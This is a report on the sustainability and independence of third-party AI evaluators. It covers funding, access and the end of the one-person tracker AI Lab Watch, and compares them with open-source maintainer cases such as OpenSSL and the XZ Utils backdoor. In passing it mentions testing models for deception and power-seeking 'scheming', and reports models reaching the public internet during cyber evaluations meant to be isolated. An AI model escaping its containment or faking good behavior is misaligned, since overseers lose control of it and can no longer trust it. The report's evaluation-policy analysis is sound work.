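# Can independent AI evaluators last? Funding, labor, continuity and independence

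## What independent AI evaluators do and what they need to keep going

AI developers, the companies that build and release AI models, test their own products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish many of the results in system cards, the reports released with new models. Third-party evaluators are people and groups outside these companies who run their own tests or check the developers' claims. Some are nonprofits with paid staff, and others are university labs, government institutes, startups, consultancies, or individuals with websites.

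Until recently, outside checks on AI systems were voluntary and fairly informal. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their labs (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). California and Connecticut have passed laws on independent verification organizations, which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. These plans assume that evaluators will be available year after year, and that the companies they examine will not be able to cut off their resources or steer their work.

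### Four kinds of work

The most demanding kind of work is testing models directly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tests models before release, using versions as close as possible to the ones the public will get. The models it has tested recently include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other groups rank models. Many use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Chatbot Arena instead shows visitors two unlabelled answers to the same question and uses their votes to rank the models.

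A third activity is maintaining trackers, which are regularly updated public records of incidents or of what developers do, promise or release. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects reports of harm involving AI systems and relies heavily on volunteers.

Some trackers also score developers against their promises. The AI Safety Index grades the large companies partly on their answers to a questionnaire. In one set of answers, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named government institutes and several independent labs as outside testers and said they had received early versions of its o3 model. Such answers are useful, but they come from the companies being graded.

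Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, divides the field differently, into generating facts and analyzing evidence. Measuring whether a model can write malware generates a fact, while reading a company's risk report and asking whether the conclusion follows is analysis. Shlegeris doubts that one organization should always do both, because the skills differ so much. Generating facts also needs a larger budget, since it takes models, computers and engineers, while a careful reader can do much of the analysis alone with public documents.

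### Invited and uninvited work

Outside evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported outside testing of early checkpoints (versions saved during development) since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the topics included deception, offensive hacking and planning laboratory experiments. Anthropic went further in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), announcing "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit funded by donations.

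Invited evaluators can examine things that nobody else outside the company can. Until recently, though, many of them saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticizes this practice. Developers often use a model internally long before they release it, and testing the final version doesn't show how staff monitored the model during that time. Apollo cites the 2026 security incident that arose much earlier in development and involved OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Apollo has an interest in the matter because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its argument about timing is still valid.

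Kalkar and colleagues write that when developers invite evaluators to test their models, the developers largely decide what is assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what becomes public, and that some have set very short deadlines. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht adds that a frightening result can be good publicity, because a model that poses a hacking risk must also be capable. Developers can amplify such results through the access they grant and the findings they feature in system cards.

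Uninvited evaluators work from public material: released models, published policies and press reports. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 evaluations from outsiders, and found that the outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact was sparse and declining. But only developers can report with authority on where their training data came from, what their infrastructure costs and who does their content moderation. Interviews for the study suggested that companies give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a rule.

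If a company publishes nothing about its security, an uninvited evaluator can either give it a bad mark or guess how good its security is. A bad mark rewards disclosure but may be unfair to a company with good defenses. Guessing lets a company with poor defenses do better by keeping quiet. Shlegeris notes that marking companies down for not disclosing makes an evaluator easy to discredit, especially among employees who know the private facts.

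Uninvited researchers also lack an established way to report what they find. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, called on developers to protect outside researchers who investigate flaws and to set up channels for reporting those flaws.

### Why the work never ends

An AI evaluator usually can't expect to test the same model a year later. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that a model may give different answers to the same input because of its version, its settings or chance. A single run therefore establishes little, even about how the model behaves that day. Kalkar and colleagues propose tying every finding to a specific version and having evaluators reassess it after each update. A group that follows several developers has to run its tests again for each release. If it changes its tests in the meantime, it may also have to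 rerun old models to make the new scores comparable with the old ones.

Tests also become less useful over time. A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Its questions and answers can also leak into training data, and a model may then score well from memory. One defense against leaks is to hide the questions from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect developers' secrets better than evaluators'. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a newer pilot that lets an evaluator test a Google model without Google seeing the prompts. This closes one route for leaks but doesn't prevent saturation, so somebody still has to write harder questions.

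Company policies also change. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On November 16, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors and presented them as fulfilling a different promise, the voluntary White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's pledge. Anyone tracking these promises had to record the pledge, the accord and the agreements within about nine weeks and work out how they related.

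### The recurring costs

Evaluators have to pay for staff who understand frontier models, and the developers want to hire the same people. Conflict-of-interest rules can make recruitment harder still. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that cooling-off periods, during which evaluators may not take certain jobs, restrict their careers. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could usefully spend about $5 million in 2026, whereas one person can run a tracker based on public documents in the evenings.

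Computing costs rise with the number of models, tasks and repeated runs. Even when a developer doesn't charge for access, someone must spend time negotiating confidentiality, legal protection and the handling of secrets. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, expects access to become harder to get as security requirements rise.

Evaluators also have to correct errors, work that announcements seldom mention. To correct a score, an evaluator must know how it was produced. Yet people routinely report benchmark scores without the prompts, the settings or even the name of whoever ran the test, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a public catalog of evaluations that marks what their publishers left out. Keeping these details, and answering the people who dispute them, takes time long after publication.

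Evaluators now have to pay for security both to keep out intruders and to contain the models they test. Small groups rarely have the defenses needed to test the strongest models. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's accounts for public models and ran up a substantial bill in credits. In May, others probed its systems for a way to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it raised its security spending anyway. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during outside cyber evaluations, including exercises that the testing company Irregular had meant to isolate.

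### Four questions to ask of an evaluator

Funding for independent evaluators may come from donors, governments, customers or the AI developers themselves. OpenAI, for example, paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The riskiest arrangement is issuer-pays, in which the developer being evaluated chooses and pays the evaluator. The evaluator then has a reason to be lenient, since a dissatisfied client can go elsewhere.

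Evaluators can fail in different ways depending on whether paid staff, volunteers or a single enthusiast does the work. People also get more credit for launching a project than for maintaining it, so it helps to know who handles the updates in the third year.

Continuity means keeping a record current and comparable when staff, funders or models change. It can conflict with independence. An evaluator who spends years inside one company may grow too close to it, and the usual remedy is to rotate evaluators. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that each newcomer must learn the developer's systems, and that only organizations with staff to spare can use rotation.

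A funder can stop or shape an evaluator's findings by withdrawing money. A developer can do so by withdrawing its model or, if it has the right, by striking out passages.

### Three kinds of independence

An evaluator has financial independence if the company it evaluates cannot reward or punish it with money. It has access independence if the company cannot end the work by withdrawing models or data. It has editorial independence if it alone decides what to publish and when. An evaluator can have one kind of independence without another. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it depends on them for access and for "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which developers bill for use of their models). It therefore has financial independence, though not entirely, since the tokens are worth money, and it lacks access independence for much of its work.

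An evaluator can have deep access to a developer's work and still depend on the developer for that access. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture's evaluators may see a great deal, but only as long as Anthropic allows it. Redwood Research is in nearly the reverse position. Shlegeris writes that losing official relations with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

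Editorial independence is often partial. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would allow redaction only for a limited time and for narrow reasons such as security and privacy. Its conditions also include funding that continues after an unflattering result.

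Written terms may not be enough to protect an evaluator's independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's standard cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of another invitation. The example is hypothetical, so it shows an incentive but not how often evaluators act on it. That incentive exists wherever evaluators get access one engagement at a time.

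The three definitions also miss ties through shared funders and staff. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman traces how the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. An outsider could find these ties too close even if no developer pays an evaluator. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to the job, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. That is a fair defense of hiring them, but it does less to reassure a reader who wants to know why so much of the money comes from so few sources.

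### What the funding map can and cannot settle

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, provides the best evidence on funding. It traces every evaluation that developers cited in 75 public system cards, 519 in all, to its evaluator and funders. Developers did 68% of these internally, which leaves roughly 166 for everyone else. The same outside groups recur across developers, and in some cases a developer funds a group that helps evaluate it. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders repeatedly supports these groups, and the funding is significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce. If one of those funders changes its priorities, several evaluators could be affected at once.

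The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, and disclosure is poor. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Audit Cards* that most evaluation reports omit conflicts of interest and the evaluators' level of access. The map is also biased because it starts from system cards, which developers write. It leaves out uninvited tests that no developer chose to cite, so the 68% is a share of the testing that companies cite, not of all testing.

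A map of funders also doesn't show which groups survive. There appear to be no published statistics on how many AI evaluators have started, how many have closed, or how long they typically last, so the evidence on which ones keep going comes from individual cases.

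## AI Lab Watch, a tracker run by one person

AI Lab Watch was a website that scored AI companies on their preparation for catastrophic risks. Zach Stein-Perlman launched it on April 30, 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) he called it "unincorporated, unfunded" and "just me". Michael Keenan did most of the web development, but Stein-Perlman chose the criteria, did the research and set the scores.

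He planned to keep the site up to date, but wrote that readers' feedback would determine whether he kept spending most of his time on it or mostly dropped it. In the launch post, he invited job offers and help finding an institutional home. A month later, in *AI companies' commitments* (2024), he announced a page listing what companies had promised and said he intended to keep that current too.

Stein-Perlman originally wanted public attention for the project, but he told a commenter that he had realized weeks earlier that he wasn't on track to get it. He thought a scorecard designed to attract attention would need criteria that more people agreed with, recognized experts to do the scoring, and a credible organization to publish or endorse it. He expected somebody else to make one soon.

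### How the scorecard worked

Stein-Perlman listed actions that companies could take to improve safety, then looked for public evidence that each company had taken them. He grouped the criteria into seven categories and weighted each category based on its current importance for safety and on how much the criteria could reveal. A company's overall score was the weighted average of its category scores.

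On AI Lab Watch (2025) in mid-July 2025, Anthropic led with 27%, followed by Google DeepMind with 21% and OpenAI with 17%. Meta had 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. Multiplying each of Anthropic's category scores by its weight reproduces the total:

| Category | What Stein-Perlman wanted companies to do | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points toward the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test models for dangerous capabilities | 27% | 44% | 11.9 |
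| Scheming risk prevention | Prepare for models that fake good behavior to gain power | 21% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Boosting safety research | Do and publish safety research, and help outside researchers | 14% | 68% | 9.5 |
| Misuse prevention | Prepare to stop catastrophic misuse | 12% | 12% | 1.4 |
| Preparation for extreme security | Prepare to protect models and code from the most capable attackers | 12% | 3% | 0.4 |
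| Sharing risk information | Disclose incidents, risks and capabilities | 8% | 35% | 2.8 |
| Planning | Plan for dangerous capabilities to arrive soon | 6% | 14% | 0.8 |

Nearly four-fifths of Anthropic's points came from testing its models and doing safety research. The totals look low mainly because no company scored above 12% in any of the categories for scheming, misuse and extreme security, which together made up 45% of the weight.

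Weighting all seven categories equally would leave the leaders in the same order, with Anthropic at about 26%, Google DeepMind at 20% and OpenAI at 15%. The scores within each category are harder to check. Stein-Perlman described both the scores and the weights as "largely judgment calls".

This scorecard was his second. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) said he had redone the content from scratch that May. He admitted that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and that he knew of no better design. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, which designed the new site, thought the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise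 be a huge amount of prose.

Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the thread answered. Presumably 100% meant doing everything on Stein-Perlman's list to his satisfaction. If so, readers could use the percentages to compare companies on a given day, but not to reliably track change over time, especially after he rewrote the list.

He also couldn't assess what companies kept secret, a problem all uninvited evaluators share. When a commenter suggested in 2024 that Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic, Stein-Perlman agreed, but he couldn't find objective criteria, based on public information, that would give Google credit for it. He had put disclaimers about this problem in several places, including the homepage, but they didn't change Google's score.

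### The end of updates

In May 2025 Stein-Perlman was still expanding his work. *I made a new safety scorecard* (2025) introduced a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, about companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. He expected to add much more to it in June and tentatively planned to cover companies' safeguards too.

Four months later, in September 2025, he stopped maintaining the site, according to a notice on a mirror of AI Lab Watch. His newsletter ended the same month, after 20 issues. The last one, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), describes in detail how companies lobbied on AI laws and contains no hint that it would be the last. Stein-Perlman's later posts on the Effective Altruism Forum are about donations. His LessWrong profile now describes his work as research on priorities for philanthropy and lists AI Lab Watch as past work.

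He doesn't appear to have given a public reason for stopping, and no one appears to have taken over the site. AI Lab Watch had a truck factor of one, meaning one person's departure was enough to stall it.

A successor could have copied the pages easily, but the detailed knowledge of seven companies behind the scores would have been harder to replace. In 2024, for instance, a commenter wanted the scorecard to credit OpenAI for committing 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling very advanced AI. Stein-Perlman replied that the promise covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and that this might be fairly little by 2027 because AI companies' use of computing was growing exponentially. Another commenter praised Google DeepMind for giving a British government institute early access to a model. Stein-Perlman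 answered that DeepMind deserved less credit than it seemed, because the institute had seen only a version with safety training and filters in place.

### Old scores that look current

After September 2025 the companies kept changing their policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) was urging Anthropic to reverse what it called a "walk-back" of its pause commitments in version 3.0 of that policy. AI Lab Watch's 27% score predates both that change and Anthropic's offer of employee-like access to METR's staff, which might have raised the score. The old score could now be too high or too low, so a reader can't correct it by guessing.

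An outdated list of commitments can mislead people more directly. A promise that a company has withdrawn can still appear to be in force, and a journalist or legislative aide might quote it.

The weights also go out of date, since Stein-Perlman based them on what was important for safety at the time. In August 2025 he wrote that companies had until recently argued that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities, but that some had begun to argue that their safeguards made dangerous models safe. That makes it much more important to assess the quality of the safeguards, which is a reason to change the criteria even if no company changes its behavior.

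Readers may not notice how old a score is. In July 2025 the scorecard carried the line "Up to date as of July 13", without a year. Anyone who saw that line in the summer of 2026 could have thought it was recent. The September 2025 notice prevents this for visitors who see it, but not for people who find the percentages in an article or a screenshot. In June 2026, the *AI Lab Watch* page on Reletter, a newsletter directory, still described the newsletter as active and weekly, nine months after its last issue.

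The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, handles this better. Its pages carry notices that nobody has actively maintained it since May 2026, so a visitor who arrives from a search engine and never sees the homepage still gets the warning. Adding such a notice takes very little effort, but the maintainer has to do it before leaving.

### Trackers with an organization behind them

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index closely resembles the project Stein-Perlman expected someone else to build. The institute is a nonprofit that has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. It released recent editions of the index in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

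For the latest edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied mainly on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures. The institute's questionnaire could in principle reveal facts that an outsider like Stein-Perlman couldn't see, but only five companies completed it. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond.

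A panel makes the index less dependent on any one person. If a reviewer leaves, the institute can recruit another, who would have a written procedure to follow. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) has chapters on its method and limitations and an appendix of grading sheets for each category. The index still depends on the institute's willingness to fund and publish it, so if the institute lost interest, it could end the index as abruptly as Stein-Perlman ended his site.

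Having an organization run a tracker also doesn't guarantee that results are comparable from one edition to the next. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published that December, reviewers graded eight companies on 35 indicators. By the following July, the index covered nine companies and 37 indicators. A company's grade could therefore change partly because the indicators had changed, although this change was small compared with Stein-Perlman's complete rewrite.

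Stein-Perlman's categories in AI Lab Watch were mostly about extreme risks, whereas the index also has a category for current harms. In December 2025, the index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C, but Stein-Perlman had placed Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI five months earlier. Still, both scorecards put the same three companies well ahead of the others they both covered, and both rated the whole industry as poorly prepared for the most extreme dangers. No company got better than a D for existential safety in the December index. This agreement is only modest support for either scorecard, since it might well come from the graders having similar worries.

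The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' commitments, is closer to AI Lab Watch in subject. Stein-Perlman has recommended it to donors, noting that it had a small funding gap and took no industry money. He has also written that it can't take money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. If so, the group is financially independent of the companies it watches but must do without one of the largest donors in AI safety. Other donors can fill a small gap more easily, but they may have to do so every year.

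### The case for working alone

AI Lab Watch shows how quickly one informed person can respond. On May 17, 2024, Stein-Perlman posted about Google DeepMind's new Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and the next day he published a critique calling the framework "weak and unambitious". In 2025 he criticized xAI's new framework within about two weeks of its release. The AI Safety Index, whose panel grades companies twice a year, can't easily respond that fast, and its next edition didn't appear until December.

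He could also be blunter than most institutions, and was probably more open about his own uncertainty. He called xAI's framework "dreadful" in the title of a post, and in his last newsletter he described an OpenAI letter about a California bill as "wrong/deceitful". In the same newsletter he wrote that he thought the California bill and a similar one in New York were too weak to matter much, but that he deferred to experts he trusted who were more optimistic, for reasons he didn't really understand.

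The site relied on public information, so no AI company could have shut it down, and Stein-Perlman had no funder or employer to please when he launched it. The one weak point was his own career, because a person who rates companies while looking for work might hesitate to offend a future employer, and AI companies hire many people with his skills. There is no sign that this affected his scores, and he went into philanthropy rather than to an AI company.

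AI Lab Watch cost more to run than it appeared to. It had no funding when it started, but Stein-Perlman was spending most of his time on it, and somebody had to cover his living expenses, even if he did so himself. Few people can work without funding for long, and those who can are free to stop whenever something else seems more important. If he had been paid a salary to run the site, he could still have quit, but his employer could have hired a replacement.

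How much the fragility matters depends on what the person produces. Stein-Perlman's critique of xAI's framework is still useful because it was about a particular document at a particular time, and readers can check it against that document. The same goes for his account of the companies' lobbying in 2025. But a table of current scores needs somebody to recheck every company after each important change, so anyone starting one alone would do well to find a second maintainer, or at least decide in advance how to mark the table when the updates end.

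## OpenSSL and XZ Utils, widely used software with few maintainers

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy and change. Small groups of volunteers have kept much of it running for decades, and their projects usually have a public log of every change and who made it. Researchers have used these logs to study what happens to thousands of projects when the main people leave. Nobody can yet do this for AI evaluators. Two projects, OpenSSL and XZ Utils, became famous because only a few people maintained software that a great many computers relied on.

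### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a software library that other programs use to encrypt internet traffic. In 2014 about two-thirds of web servers used it. That April, security researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read the memory of affected servers, including passwords and encryption keys. The bug had been in the code for about two years.

Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project through the OpenSSL Software Foundation, wrote a few days later in a blog post (available through Zeus News) that the foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. The magazine acmqueue estimated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines of code.

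OpenSSL wasn't quite that poor, because its programmers also did consulting at $250 an hour. But the foundation had never taken in more than $1 million in a year, and only one member of the team, Stephen Henson, had no job besides OpenSSL. Customers almost always paid for specific products such as new features, not for reviewing old code or improving security. The foundation also had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody had time to carry out. An evaluator funded by consulting could have the same problem if customers pay for new tests but not for maintaining old ones.

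In the week after the Heartbleed news, about 200 people donated a total of $9,000. Marquess thought the project needed at least six full-time people and that the companies and governments using OpenSSL should pay for them.

The companies acted quickly once they knew the danger. On April 24, 17 days after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit consortium, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative to fund important open-source projects. The foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* (2014) listed 12 companies as founding backers, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. By the end of May the fund had reached $5.4 million, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014). OpenSSL's share would pay for two full-time programmers, according to domain-b's *Open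 SSL Project receives funding from the new Core Infrastructure Initiative* (2014). Two was well short of six, but far more than small donors could have supported.

### XZ Utils and the wrong successor

XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools included in many Linux systems. Lasse Collin designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008 and was still maintaining the software, unpaid, in 2021. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and code records to reconstruct how Collin came to share control.

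In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, harmless fixes. The following spring, two other correspondents started complaining about slow progress. One wrote that Collin had lost interest and that nothing would happen until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". The other sympathized and suggested that he hand over part of the work.

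By the end of June 2022, Collin was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer. By the end of December, Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a release. In February 2024 Tan published another release, which contained a backdoor, a hidden way to run commands on other people's computers. Andres Freund, a programmer, discovered it the following month, when it had reached mainly test versions of Linux systems. Cox thinks the people who wrote to complain were probably invented to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

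Collin had followed much of the usual advice for a lone maintainer. He found a willing contributor, watched that person's work for more than a year, and handed over responsibility in stages. But nobody else had the job of checking the newcomer, and Collin was too stretched to do it thoroughly, so having two maintainers instead of one made the project look safer than it was. A salary might have given him more time, but he would still have had to decide whom to trust. A second reviewer from one of the companies that used XZ might have helped more.

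Collin was able to recover the project because he alone controlled its main website and a separate copy of the code. Tan had access only to the parts hosted on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, as Collin explains in *xz backdoor* (2024), published under his GitHub name, Larhzu. Collin published clean versions two months after the discovery and opened an account for donations in January 2025. He was still signing releases of the Java version in late 2025.

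A tracker that accepts help from strangers runs a similar risk. A new editor could bias the grades in a company's favor, and readers might find that harder to detect than malicious code, since grades depend partly on judgment.

### Measuring dependence on a few people

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, devised a way to estimate a software project's truck factor, the number of departures it would take to stall it, from the log of changes. They first work out who knows each file well enough to maintain it, using a formula that other researchers had fitted to earlier data:

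Score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the person created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the person has made to the file, and AC is the number everyone else has made. A person counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the file's highest score.

Suppose Ana created a file and has changed it five times, Ben has changed it ten times, and Cem once. Ana scores 4.41, Ben 4.31 and Cem 2.57, so Ana and Ben count as authors and Cem doesn't. Ben scores slightly less than Ana despite making twice as many changes, because the formula gives so much credit for creating a file. Several programmers who saw their own projects' results complained about this weighting, which can credit founders who left long ago.

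The next step is to remove the person who is an author of the most files, and repeat until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor. For example, the project might have ten files. Ana is an author of six and Ben of four, including two he shares with Ana. Cem is the only author of the remaining two.

| People remaining | Files that still have an author | People removed |
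|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Cem | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Ben and Cem | 6 of 10 | 1 |
| Cem | 2 of 10 | 2 |

The truck factor is therefore two. If Ben didn't know the two files he shares with Ana, only four files would still have an author after she left, and the truck factor would be one. Teaching him those two files would raise it to two.

Avelino and his co-authors applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub. The truck factor was one in 34% of them and two in another 31%. Linux had the highest, at 57. They then asked the programmers whether losing these people would put their project in trouble. Of the 62 projects with usable replies, 39% agreed, 10% partly agreed and 43% disagreed. Those who disagreed most often thought somebody else would take over. A low truck factor is a reason to worry, but it doesn't mean that a project will fail.

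The truck factor also depends heavily on which files the researchers include. Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when they counted the thousands of short installation recipes that users had contributed, and two when they left the recipes out.

### How often somebody takes over

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, studied 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found that 315 (16%) had lost all the main programmers they depended on at least once. Of these, 128 (41%) attracted at least one new main programmer after the latest such loss. In 86% of those 128 projects, only one person took over, so many of them probably depended on a single person again.

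The 16% is probably too low for most purposes. The researchers counted someone as having left if the person's last change came at least a year before the project's most recent change. If a lone programmer stopped and nobody else changed the code afterward, the project would not count as abandoned. The total could therefore leave out a software project that ended as AI Lab Watch did.

*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with 36,464 projects, most of them smaller. Each had at least ten contributors and 20 stars, a rough sign of popularity on GitHub. About 90% had lost all their main programmers at least once, and only 27% of those found a new one. The increase from 16% to 90% comes partly from including less popular projects, and probably also from how *Myth* defined leaving. It appears to have counted anyone who made no changes for a year as having left, even if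 the whole project was inactive.

Both studies also count some long breaks as departures. When Avelino and his co-authors tested the one-year limit, they found that 18% of main programmers had at some point returned after more than a year away. The surviving projects in the 2019 study were younger than the others when they lost their main programmers, but those in the 2024 study were older. Both studies found that most projects don't recover, and 27% is probably the better estimate of a small project's chance of recovery.

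The 2019 study also surveyed 33 people who had taken over a project. More than half said they did it because they used the software themselves. The most common obstacle was lack of time, followed by difficulty getting permission to change the main copy of the code, sometimes because the old maintainers had disappeared. A maintainer can prevent the second obstacle by giving a trusted person access in advance. Past contributors are the obvious candidates, since they alone carried out about half of the rescues.

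Coelho and Valente (2017), in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, asked maintainers why they had stopped. They started with GitHub's 5,000 most popular projects and established why 104 had failed. The most common cause, in 27 cases, was a stronger competitor. Another 20 projects had become obsolete. Lack of time and lack of interest accounted for 18 each, and outdated technology for 14. Maintainers' own circumstances mattered a great deal, but many projects ended because people no longer needed them. That can happen to evaluators too, and it isn't always a loss, since a tracker could reasonably close if a better one replaced it.

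Copying the code rarely saved these projects. Half had at least 400 copies on GitHub, but for three-quarters of them the most popular copy had at most about 13 stars. Only two copies became widely used, one of them run by Google. In five cases volunteers offered to join the abandoned project, but the owner either didn't answer or didn't accept, and one owner wanted to see a detailed plan first.

### Pay and burnout

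Most maintainers earn little or nothing from this work. Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, surveyed more than 400 of them in mid-2024 and found that 60% were not paid (*60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*). *What open source maintainers shared with us* (Swillus, 2024) describes a separate survey of 536 maintainers that spring, in which 33% were unpaid and wanted pay, about 30% earned something but not enough to live on, and almost a third worked alone. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, a public program for open-source software, ran that survey to design a paid fellowship, so the survey may have attracted people who needed money.

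Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, an undated report on another survey, says that 22% of maintainers had quit a project and 36% had considered it. Of these people, who could give several reasons, 54% cited other priorities in life and work, 51% lost interest, 44% burnout and 38% inadequate pay. Burnout therefore contributed to roughly a quarter of everyone surveyed quitting or considering it. It was a serious problem but not the most common reason, and a salary doesn't necessarily restore a maintainer's interest.

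Nobody knows to what extent funding reduces burnout among maintainers. *BurnRiSc* (2026) explains that researchers have had to recruit participants for questionnaires and interviews, which keeps samples small. They haven't been able to test whether the risk of burnout falls when a project gets steady funding or joins a foundation.

### What helps a project last

Paying maintainers seems to get more work done. *Measuring the Invisible* (2026) estimated that projects funded by the Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, had about 2.4 times as many commits (recorded changes to the code) as they would have had without the money. The paper treats this figure as an indication of the direction of the effect, not its precise size. It found no significant effect on the number of contributors, releases or problems resolved. The money apparently let the existing contributors do more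 but didn't bring in others who could replace them.

The evidence on donations is weaker. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that donations don't consistently lead to more activity. The number of users eligible to receive money through GitHub's sponsorship program more than tripled between June 2022 and March 2026, to over 49,000, according to *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026), though eligible users don't necessarily have sponsors. That paper also cites research in which sponsored programmers were more active, but this may be because people prefer to sponsor programmers who are already active.

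Paid maintainers report taking more care over security than unpaid ones. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that 75% of paid maintainers in a Tidelift survey used tools that scan code for errors, compared with 59% of unpaid maintainers. This doesn't prove that pay made the difference, because companies may choose to pay the most careful people.

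Direct salaries for maintainers are still rare. The Sovereign Tech Agency's fellowship paid six maintainers during 2025, according to the agency's *The Sovereign Tech Fellowship*. The fellowship is a pilot, and nobody yet knows whether those six will stay longer than they would have without it.

A foundation can hold money, sign contracts and hire a replacement, but it may become inactive too. The Point Cloud Library, software for processing 3D scans, had a nonprofit's support and an unusually high truck factor of six. All six people had left by June 2015, and the nonprofit had stopped updating its website the year before.

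Planned handover is much cheaper, although the evidence for it is mostly programmers' opinions. In the 2016 survey by Avelino and colleagues, respondents mentioned documentation far more often than anything else as a way to reduce the harm from losing key people. The Homebrew Cask project had already lost its main author and was doing fine, which a member credited to thorough documentation and colleagues ready to teach newcomers the rules. XZ shows that a good handover also needs someone to vet the successor and a way to revoke access.

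### The LM Evaluation Harness

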